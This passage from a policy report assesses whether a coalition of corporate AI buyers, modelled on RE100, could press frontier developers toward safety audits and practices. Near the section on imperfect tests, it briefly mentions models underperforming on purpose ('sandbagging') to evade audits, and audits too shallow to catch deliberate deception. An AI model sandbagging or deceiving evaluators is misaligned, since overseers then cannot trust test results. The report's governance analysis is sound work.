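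*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes adding three standard questions to procurement and excluding any supplier that doesn't answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that governments could require an outside audit before buying AI for health care or defence. It expresses less certainty that companies would demand audits. Companies would have more reason to demand them if the law made clear who pays when an AI system causes harm.

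### How much developers depend on business customers

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows in unusual detail who pays a leading developer. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, with 79% from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the usage fees to enterprise customers. Businesses' actual share of revenue could be somewhat different, because companies also buy subscriptions and some individual programmers pay by usage.

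OpenAI probably depends less on businesses. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling to companies, so a buyers' coalition would have little leverage over them.

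Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it in 2025, so losing either would have cost Anthropic about $550 million a year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The five largest together supplied about 25%, or $8.3 billion, and their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

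About 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. Excluding the five largest, they spent at most about $1.5 million each on average. A coalition of 443 such customers, the same number as RE100 has members, would account for less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, while each of the five largest accounts for about 5% on average. A coalition would gain more from recruiting one of those five than several hundred typical large customers, much as a few technology companies dominate the market for power purchase agreements (PPAs).

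The biggest customers may not want to join a buyer coalition. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools built on several developers' models. If they are right, the customers with the most leverage sell AI themselves, and a safety condition that delayed a new model would also delay their products.

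A coalition's share of a developer's revenue also shrinks unless its spending grows as fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). It reached $17.0 billion in the third. A coalition that supplied 4% of revenue in the first quarter and kept its spending constant would have supplied about 1% in the third.

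Most buyers have some leverage because they can leave quickly. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of September 2026, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. Before the filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had listed the amount of contractually committed usage among the things investors would want to know.

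Anthropic is trying to discourage customers from switching to other developers by offering lower prices to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. A company that takes the discount can't credibly threaten to leave until the contract runs out, so its best time to ask for a safety condition is just before it signs.

### Sales through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell AI models through online marketplaces. These marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar they brought in during 2025, 龙 reports.

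A cloud marketplace makes it easier for buyers to switch AI developers. A company that gets Claude through Google can try Google's own Gemini models there without setting up a new supplier. But if the company buys through its existing agreement with the cloud company, it may never negotiate with Anthropic, and its purchasing staff may have no occasion to raise safety.

The three cloud companies could have far more power in a coalition than any ordinary customer. If they all required a safety practice from every developer in their marketplaces, a developer in Anthropic's position would have to comply or risk almost half its revenue. But the cloud companies' motives are mixed. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, so it loses money if Anthropic's sales fall. Google also owns part of Anthropic but competes with it, and could use a safety condition to hinder a rival. Antitrust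 regulators are already paying attention to these relationships, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026).

### Whether scarce computing power lets developers refuse

A developer loses little when some customers leave if it has more customers than it can serve, because others will take the computing power they were using. It loses much more if it has computing power to spare. By early November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the coming decades, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It owes much of that money however little its customers use, so if a large group left and nobody replaced it, Anthropic would lose the revenue but still have most of the cost.

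The evidence on how scarce capacity was in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which suggests its existing capacity couldn't meet demand. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions reports that less new data-centre capacity than expected would open over the following year.

On the other hand, Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that could sell all its capacity at existing prices would have little reason to cut them. OpenAI was cutting prices too, so Anthropic may have feared losing customers even while it was short of capacity.

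There seems to be no public case of a developer rejecting a buyer's safety condition because other customers were waiting, perhaps because developers have received few such conditions.

### What buyers ask for now

Most buyers ask AI developers for very little. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, published in May 2026 by the British technology trade association techUK, found that buyers rarely request model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it and where it fails. Leading developers publish model cards for free, so asking for one is about the smallest safety request a buyer could make.

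techUK's explanation is that most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. It also found that suppliers disclose too little, and that buyers lack the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. Sometimes a supplier switches on AI features in software a company already uses, without the company knowing. A coalition can't put conditions on a purchase that its members don't know they have made.

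These findings come from a half-day workshop in March 2026 that included AI suppliers, lawyers and consultants as well as buyers. Because the workshop was not a survey, it doesn't show precisely how many companies make each request. A large bank may well be more demanding than the typical buyer techUK describes.

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as challenges in AI adoption. A company can care about all three out of self-interest without considering whether a model could help someone else attack a power grid.

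The American federal government sets terms for the language models it buys. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), they cover truth-seeking, neutrality and transparency. A large buyer can therefore write conditions on a model's behaviour into its contracts, though these terms have little to do with whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities.

A coalition could help with buyers' lack of knowledge even if it had no leverage. A few specialists could read every model card for several hundred members, much as CEBA taught companies how to sign PPAs.

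### What the law already requires

A buyer's safety condition adds little if the law already requires the developer to meet it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits that Illinois will require. The table lists the duties most relevant to a large frontier developer.

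| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | since January 2026 | publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | from January 2027 | similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
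| EU AI Act | duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | test the most powerful models and reduce serious risks; secure them; report serious incidents; give documentation to companies that build on any general-purpose model |

A safety framework is a developer's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These state laws already require every large frontier developer they cover to publish one, so a coalition that asked only for a published framework would get nothing new. Nor would it get anything new by asking for incident reports to officials or, from 2028, for an annual audit of the kind Illinois requires.

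The developer has a lot of freedom over what goes into the framework, and the incident reports go to officials, not customers. Buyers could add something by asking for more than the minimum on either, and by asking for audits before 2028.

The legal minimum is likely to keep rising. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety work is moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements. The lead sponsors of the three state laws were still worried in September 2026, when they called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A condition that goes beyond the law today could become a legal duty two years later. That would be good for safety, but the coalition would then need a new demand.

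### What a coalition's threat is worth

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and earns 4% of it, or $400 million, from members of an AI buyers' coalition. Half of that is profit. The coalition asks for a safety practice, and the developer thinks that if it refuses, there is a 25% chance that the members will leave. Its expected loss from refusing is:

$10 billion × 4% × 50% × 25% = $50 million a year

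If the developer cares only about profit, it will accept a condition that costs $30 million a year and refuse one that costs $70 million. It would readily accept an outside audit that costs $5 million.

Holding back a new model is much more expensive. If the model would raise revenue by 10%, a three-month delay would cost $250 million in sales, or $125 million in profit. The delay would be worthwhile only if the developer expected that the members would otherwise stop buying from it for more than two and a half years.

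The $50 million is far more than the largest fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act, which is $1 million. A coalition that promised to leave any developer found to have broken that law would therefore add substantially to the incentive to obey it, even if the coalition set no requirements of its own. It would add less in Europe, where the EU can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For this developer, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

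The 4%, the 50% and the 25% can all change a great deal with circumstances:

| Situation | Revenue lost | Profit margin | Chance of leaving | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4% | 50% | 25% | $50 million |
| Other customers take over half the capacity | 2% | 50% | 25% | $25 million |
| The freed capacity stands idle | 4% | 90% | 25% | $90 million |
| Bad publicity drives away other customers | 6% | 50% | 25% | $75 million |
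| Members would find it hard to switch | 4% | 50% | 10% | $20 million |
| Members already use a second developer | 4% | 50% | 60% | $120 million |

New customers replace the coalition only if the developer doesn't have enough computing power to serve both. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that rate ordinary growth would cover a 4% loss in about ten days, but Anthropic would have won those new customers anyway. When the developer has idle capacity, the loss is larger than in the original example because the developer saves hardly anything by serving fewer people.

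Reputation could make a small coalition more effective. If well-known banks and hospitals publicly left a developer over safety, some of its other customers might follow. In the table, those customers account for another 2% of its revenue. Anthropic may be especially exposed because it has used trust as a selling point against OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. The effect would be weaker if the members left quietly, or if outsiders thought they had left over price.

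A developer may also care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic might therefore accept a condition it agrees with, even one that costs more than $50 million. In that case, though, it might have adopted the practice without the coalition, which raises the same question about additionality as signing a PPA for a wind farm that another buyer wanted.

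### Whether the buyers would really leave

The developer's estimate of 25% depends mostly on how much leaving would cost the members. Suppose rewriting and retesting their software and retraining their staff would cost $80 million in total. Each member that leaves pays its own share, but any improvement in safety benefits every customer, including those that stayed, so each member would prefer that the others leave. A developer that understands this may lower its estimate of the chance of a joint departure to 10%, which reduces its expected loss to $20 million.

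Switching is much cheaper for companies that already use two developers. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. 程 points out that leaving a developer completely is harder than moving some of the work, but a coalition doesn't need its members to leave completely. If members were almost certain to move half their spending, the developer's expected loss would be almost $100 million.

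These companies switched because a rival's model was better or because Anthropic had become a competitor. Nobody has shown that they would switch for the sake of safety, especially to a worse model. The coalition's members also need a developer to switch to. If every leading developer refused the condition, members would have to give up the best models altogether, and the developers would know they were unlikely to do that. If one developer accepts early, the threat to leave the others becomes far more credible.

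Buyers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cursor, for example, built its own model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This option gives buyers more bargaining power over price, but switching doesn't improve safety if the open-weight developer doesn't meet the condition either.

Competition law is another constraint. Singh notes that American antitrust law prohibits anticompetitive group boycotts, and a joint refusal to buy could look like one. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they act on it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to ease similar fears among developers who want to work together on safety.

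## How a pledge by AI buyers could be designed from this record

No private coalition has tried to make its AI purchases depend on safety practices, so any design for such a pledge is a guess based mostly on how companies have bought renewable electricity. Researchers have studied AI audits and voluntary commitments by AI developers and polluting industries, but nobody has tested whether a group of buyers can change what a frontier developer does.

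The main parts of RE100 have rough counterparts in AI. The pairings are inferences, and each of them fails somewhere.

| RE100 | AI buyers' coalition |
|---|---|
| Unbundled certificate | Safety badge that a developer earns for what it already does |
| PPA | Multi-year commitment that pays for named new work |
| Limit on plant age | Credit only for practices begun after the pledge |
| Recognised share | Results that the coalition checks itself |
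| Lobbying for renewable power | Asking governments to require the practice of every developer |

### Badges for existing conduct

A safety badge is any certificate or score that a developer can show its customers, and a few already exist. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) suggests that public buyers could use Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators.

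A developer that already meets a badge's requirements can get the badge for little more than the cost of the paperwork, much as the owner of an old dam can sell renewable-energy certificates. For instance, it could raise a transparency score by publishing documents it had already written. This would give customers useful information for choosing between developers, but it would not make the models safer.

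Only one company can claim each renewable-energy certificate, so enough demand could in principle use up the surplus from old plants. But an AI developer can show the same badge to any number of customers. Extra demand therefore gives a developer that already has the badge no reason to do more, although it gives other developers a reason to earn one.

A badge can change conduct only at developers that don't yet qualify for it or that would otherwise lower their standards. A coalition should find out how many such developers there are before choosing a badge.

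### Paying for named new work

A more ambitious pledge could follow the model of a PPA. Buyers would commit money for several years to specific work that the developer would otherwise not do, such as an outside audit or longer testing before release.

A coalition could also buy a safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could build on when arguing that their own systems are safe. Developers do not make these available. A hospital would want one for its own benefit, which makes it a promising first purchase for a coalition. If developers already have internal versions, though, the buyers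 would mostly be paying to have them edited.

If 200 members each committed $50,000 a year for five years, their commitments would total $10 million a year. A wind-farm developer needs a commitment like this to get a loan, but a company as large as Anthropic can afford a $10 million audit without one.

The promise would matter much more to an auditor, which has to hire scarce specialists before it earns anything from their work. O'Shaughnessy thinks voluntary buyers help renewable developers by providing extra revenue, signing contracts that lower their risk and signaling long-term demand. An AI coalition's spending could help audit firms in all three ways, though it would do little for a rich AI developer.

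Members could therefore pay the auditor directly and ask the developer only for access, which would also reduce a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

If there are only enough qualified people for ten thorough audits a year, a coalition that pays for one may still displace another developer's audit. A five-year contract should help more than a one-year contract because it gives the auditor time to train new people.

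A long commitment to the developer would also weaken the members' threat to leave, so their contracts would need to let them leave without penalty if the developer refuses the auditor access or misses the deadline for the work. Longer testing would require a promise that is even harder to keep, because members would have to keep buying the old model while a rival sold a better one.

### Counting only what began after the pledge

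RE100's age limit still lets a company claim power from a wind farm that opened ten years before the first purchase. An AI coalition could be stricter from the start and give credit only for practices that a developer started after the pledge.

The pledge's starting date would matter a great deal, because developers keep making new promises. In December 2026 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

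A coalition that launched in 2027 and asked these companies to hire an auditor would therefore be asking for something they had already promised, much as buying power from an old dam adds no new renewable capacity. It could add something by requiring a finished audit by a fixed date or by specifying who may do it. According to Desai, the accord behind these promises does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter definitions, but buyers still need those definitions.

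The comparison with power plants fails here because an old dam keeps running whether or not anyone buys its certificates, while a safety team costs money every year and a developer can disband it. If only new practices earn credit, a developer could earn it by replacing an old test with a similar one under another name. Developers that took safety seriously early would also get less credit than those that started late.

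A coalition could address both problems by buying only from developers that keep up their existing practices, and counting only new practices when it estimates its own effect. If members have paid for a practice since it began, it should still count in year five, as a long power purchase agreement does under RE100's rules.

Safety tests also go out of date much faster than wind farms. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. It proposes that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

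### How much of $10 million is new

Suppose a developer reports $10 million of safety work under the pledge. It had already planned $8 million of that, so $2 million is new. If it also cuts $1 million from safety work that the pledge doesn't cover, the net gain is:

$10 million − $8 million − $1 million = $1 million

The displaced share, in the terms used for power contracts, is 90%. Other figures give very different results:

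| Case | Reported | Already planned | Cut elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10m | $8m | $1m | $1m |
| No cuts | $10m | $8m | none | $2m |
| Mostly new work | $10m | $2m | $1m | $7m |
| Large cuts | $10m | $8m | $3m | −$1m |

The developer reports the same $10 million in every row, but in the last row it does less safety work than it would have done without the pledge.

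The coalition could check the $10 million against invoices and payroll. The $8 million is much harder to verify, because the developer has a strong incentive to describe planned work as new. An auditor could look at budgets from before the pledge, and the developer's legal duties and public promises would set a minimum for what it should have done anyway. These checks would still miss a developer that anticipated the pledge, delayed a plan for six months and then presented it as new.

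Spending is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose the $1 million cut had paid to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model and could be run by a thief without the developer's safeguards. If the extra $2 million went on glossy reports, spending would rise by $1 million, but the public would probably be less safe. An auditor would have to check what work the developer had stopped as well as what it had started.

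### Results the coalition checks itself

AI developers' record on voluntary promises gives buyers good reason not to rely on the developers' own reports. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

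Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may protect their weights well without disclosing it. Their scores would then be like the renewable claims that RE100 could not recognise because members had left out country data. A buyer can't tell whether a developer with a zero has poor security or hasn't disclosed its practices, which is why the study argues that companies should disclose, in a form outsiders can verify, how they keep their commitments.

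An AI coalition could publish a breakdown for each developer, like the one that Climate Group now publishes of each RE100 member's claims:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepted | An independent firm has finished a new audit |
| Existing practice | The developer already ran the test before the pledge |
| Missing evidence | The developer reports a test but won't show the results |
| Wrong scope | The audit covers a different model from the one members use |
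| Not credible | The auditor helped to design the controls it checked |

It would also be worth printing the developer's own claims alongside, as RE100 did for three years, so that readers could see the gap.

Checking would be far harder than it is for RE100. Climate Group aims to verify a member's complete electricity data within three weeks, mostly by comparing figures. An AI auditor needs specialists, access to internal records and several months for a thorough audit.

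RE100 also checks its own members, who accepted its rules when they joined. An AI coalition would have to check developers that had not agreed to its rules, and then check that its members bought from the ones that passed. Competition law complicates this because, according to ProMarket, information sharing is also among the joint actions that can break American antitrust law. It would probably be safer for an independent body to publish the results and for each member to decide for itself what to buy.

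### Asking governments to bind every developer

A buyers' coalition can't put pressure on a developer that doesn't want its members' business, but a law can cover every developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the burden while the public stays exposed to the least responsible. The coalition could therefore lobby governments, as RE100 does, to require of every developer what its members already ask of their own suppliers.

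The coalition could build on existing efforts. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Government purchasing is another route. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that federal procurement can impose a licensing requirement even though the president's June 2026 order on AI disclaims one.

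RE100's experience suggests that an AI pledge should make precise requests. China fixed the specific faults that RE100 had identified in China's certificates, while South Korea's 100 GW target had so many other causes that nobody can say what RE100 contributed. An AI pledge should also cover lobbying by members' trade associations, which RE100's pledge does not clearly do. Otherwise, a bank could demand audits from its AI supplier while helping to fund a trade association's campaign against a law requiring them.

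The AI coalition would have a harder political job than RE100. RE100 asks for more of a product that its members want to buy, and wind and solar developers support it. AI buyers would be asking for rules that could delay the products they use, possibly against the wishes of the companies that make them. But they might have better evidence to offer. If three developers had passed an audit at a known cost, a fourth would struggle to convince parliament that passing one was impossible.

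### Risk that no meter can count

A meter gives a total of megawatt-hours that honest people will agree on, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe. That chance depends on the developer's security, its unreleased models, its managers' judgement and much else. *AI Governance through Markets* argues that procurement standards need universally applicable measures of AI safety before they can work in practice.

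Buyers can pay for safety work without measuring risk. They can specify how long an audit lasts and what the auditor may see, even if they disagree about how much safer the audit makes anyone. Private standards have worked well elsewhere. *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) credits private initiatives with a 97% fall in dolphin deaths worldwide.

Observers on fishing boats can count dead dolphins, so everyone could see whether the standards for dolphin-safe tuna were working. An AI coalition might go many years without learning whether its conditions had prevented anything. Private buyers also weren't solely responsible for the results with dolphins, because governments agreed limits on dolphin deaths during the 1990s.

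Tests are imperfect even for narrow questions. A model may have seen the test during training, or it may perform badly on purpose (called "sandbagging"). To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with limited internal information |
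| 2 | Months at least | One or more systems, internal records, and interviews with staff |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and anything else that causes concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Models, hardware and management, with checks for active deception |

According to the paper, as of January 2026 level 1 was achievable, level 2 was expected to be ready by about the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. An audit at the lower levels can find mistakes but is much less likely to catch a developer that sets out to deceive.

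A coalition that bought level 1 audits would therefore rely heavily on the developer's honesty. That is a serious weakness, but the audits can still be useful. British and American government institutes have found safety problems when testing models before release, and the developers dealt with them.

### A tested product from a dangerous developer

A developer could sell members a carefully tested product and leave its most dangerous research unchanged. The members would feel reassured, and their money would help pay for that research. This is probably the most damaging objection for a coalition that wants to reduce catastrophic risk.

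*Frontier AI Auditing* calls one form of the problem "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal tool with much wider permissions than the public product. The audit's findings are true about that system but misleading about the company. A developer can also protect its public product well while leaving its model weights exposed to theft.

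RE100's pledge covers all of a member's electricity, so a company can't run its headquarters on wind power and leave out its factories. An AI coalition could similarly require each supplier to undergo an audit of the whole company, including unreleased models, before members buy any of its products. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditing whole companies, and its level 2 audits begin to do so.

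A developer might well refuse to let a customer inspect its secret research, since paying for a chatbot gives the customer only a weak claim to see it, and the developer would worry about leaks. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective acquirers under strict terms. Rubio-Licht reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" to check developers' safety practices.

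A product audit might still be worth having if it were all the coalition could get. A hospital has good reason to want to know whether the tool its doctors use is reliable. But the coalition shouldn't present the result as evidence that the developer is safe.

### Whether safety work will get cheaper

RE100 was lucky to be recruiting while wind and solar power became much cheaper. Safety work may not become cheaper in the same way. Manufacturers learned to make solar panels cheaply by making huge numbers of them, but a thorough audit depends on scarce experts and takes longer as the models and the companies become more complicated.

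According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, automation should reduce some costs, but others will always remain. Some useful work also has no natural customer. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the industry systematically underinvests in the ability to respond together when prevention fails, because a few organisations bear the cost while the benefits are spread widely.

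One reply is that safety work only has to be affordable. A $10 million audit would cost about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Long delays to new models cost far more and would probably require a law that slowed every developer at once.

A buyer's claim of additionality is also easier to believe when the purchase is expensive. In the model of the western American grid, buying expensive storage added to supply, while buying cheap solar power mostly did not. AI developers will probably adopt a safety practice that pays for itself even if buyers don't ask for it. Buyers are more likely to make a difference by paying for a practice that developers consider too expensive, though fewer buyers will be willing to do so.

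### Weak conditions first, or strict ones from the start

A strict first version of the pledge might attract no members and no developers. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on purchasing, warns in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations with AI suppliers or make them fail. If the pledge started with a modest condition, members could learn how to check evidence and recruit others, and the larger group would have more leverage to ask for more later.

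Vague promises sometimes become firmer quickly. When the six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, it had four commitments and no deadlines. It gained deadlines about nine weeks later. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies signed that November, is still vague. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut models down, but agreed no shared limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google and Meta still did not sign, and a stricter text might have lost more companies.

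Starting with a weak pledge is risky because people may stop asking for anything better. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. In this working paper, the effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry took part. The claim in the published paper's abstract is slightly weaker, namely that the effect was strongest when all of them did.

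If AI works the same way, the danger grows as the coalition succeeds. A pledge by a few dozen buyers is unlikely to stop anyone from wanting a law, but a badge held by every leading developer might. Desai points out that customers may also mistake a narrow audit for a broader endorsement.

Older evidence on the other side comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), which found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater, and identified conditions in which such self-regulation leaves nobody worse off. But in the paper's theory, companies restrain themselves so that consumers won't bother to campaign for a law. They would have less reason to do this if the threat went away, so a coalition that wants voluntary improvements should keep campaigning for compulsory ones.

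Starting with weak conditions seems reasonable, provided the first version of the pledge includes dates for tightening them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed hourly matching only after many companies had built their renewable claims on annual matching, and most respondents objected. A developer that earned a badge under weak conditions would have less reason to complain about stricter ones if it had known about the change when it signed.

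A coalition might ask developers for a finished level 1 audit in 2027 and a level 2 audit of the whole company in 2028. From 2029 it could require them to fix serious faults before releasing their next model. Without this requirement, the audits may change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" without measures such as mandatory repairs.

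RE100 took more than nine years to bring in its age limit. A pledge by AI buyers would need a much faster timetable, because buyers may learn little about one year's models from a test written for the previous year's.

In the meantime, members would need to be careful about their claims. Climate Group asks companies that announce their RE100 progress to describe what is holding them back. An AI coalition could ask its members to state the level of each audit and list what the auditor did not examine.
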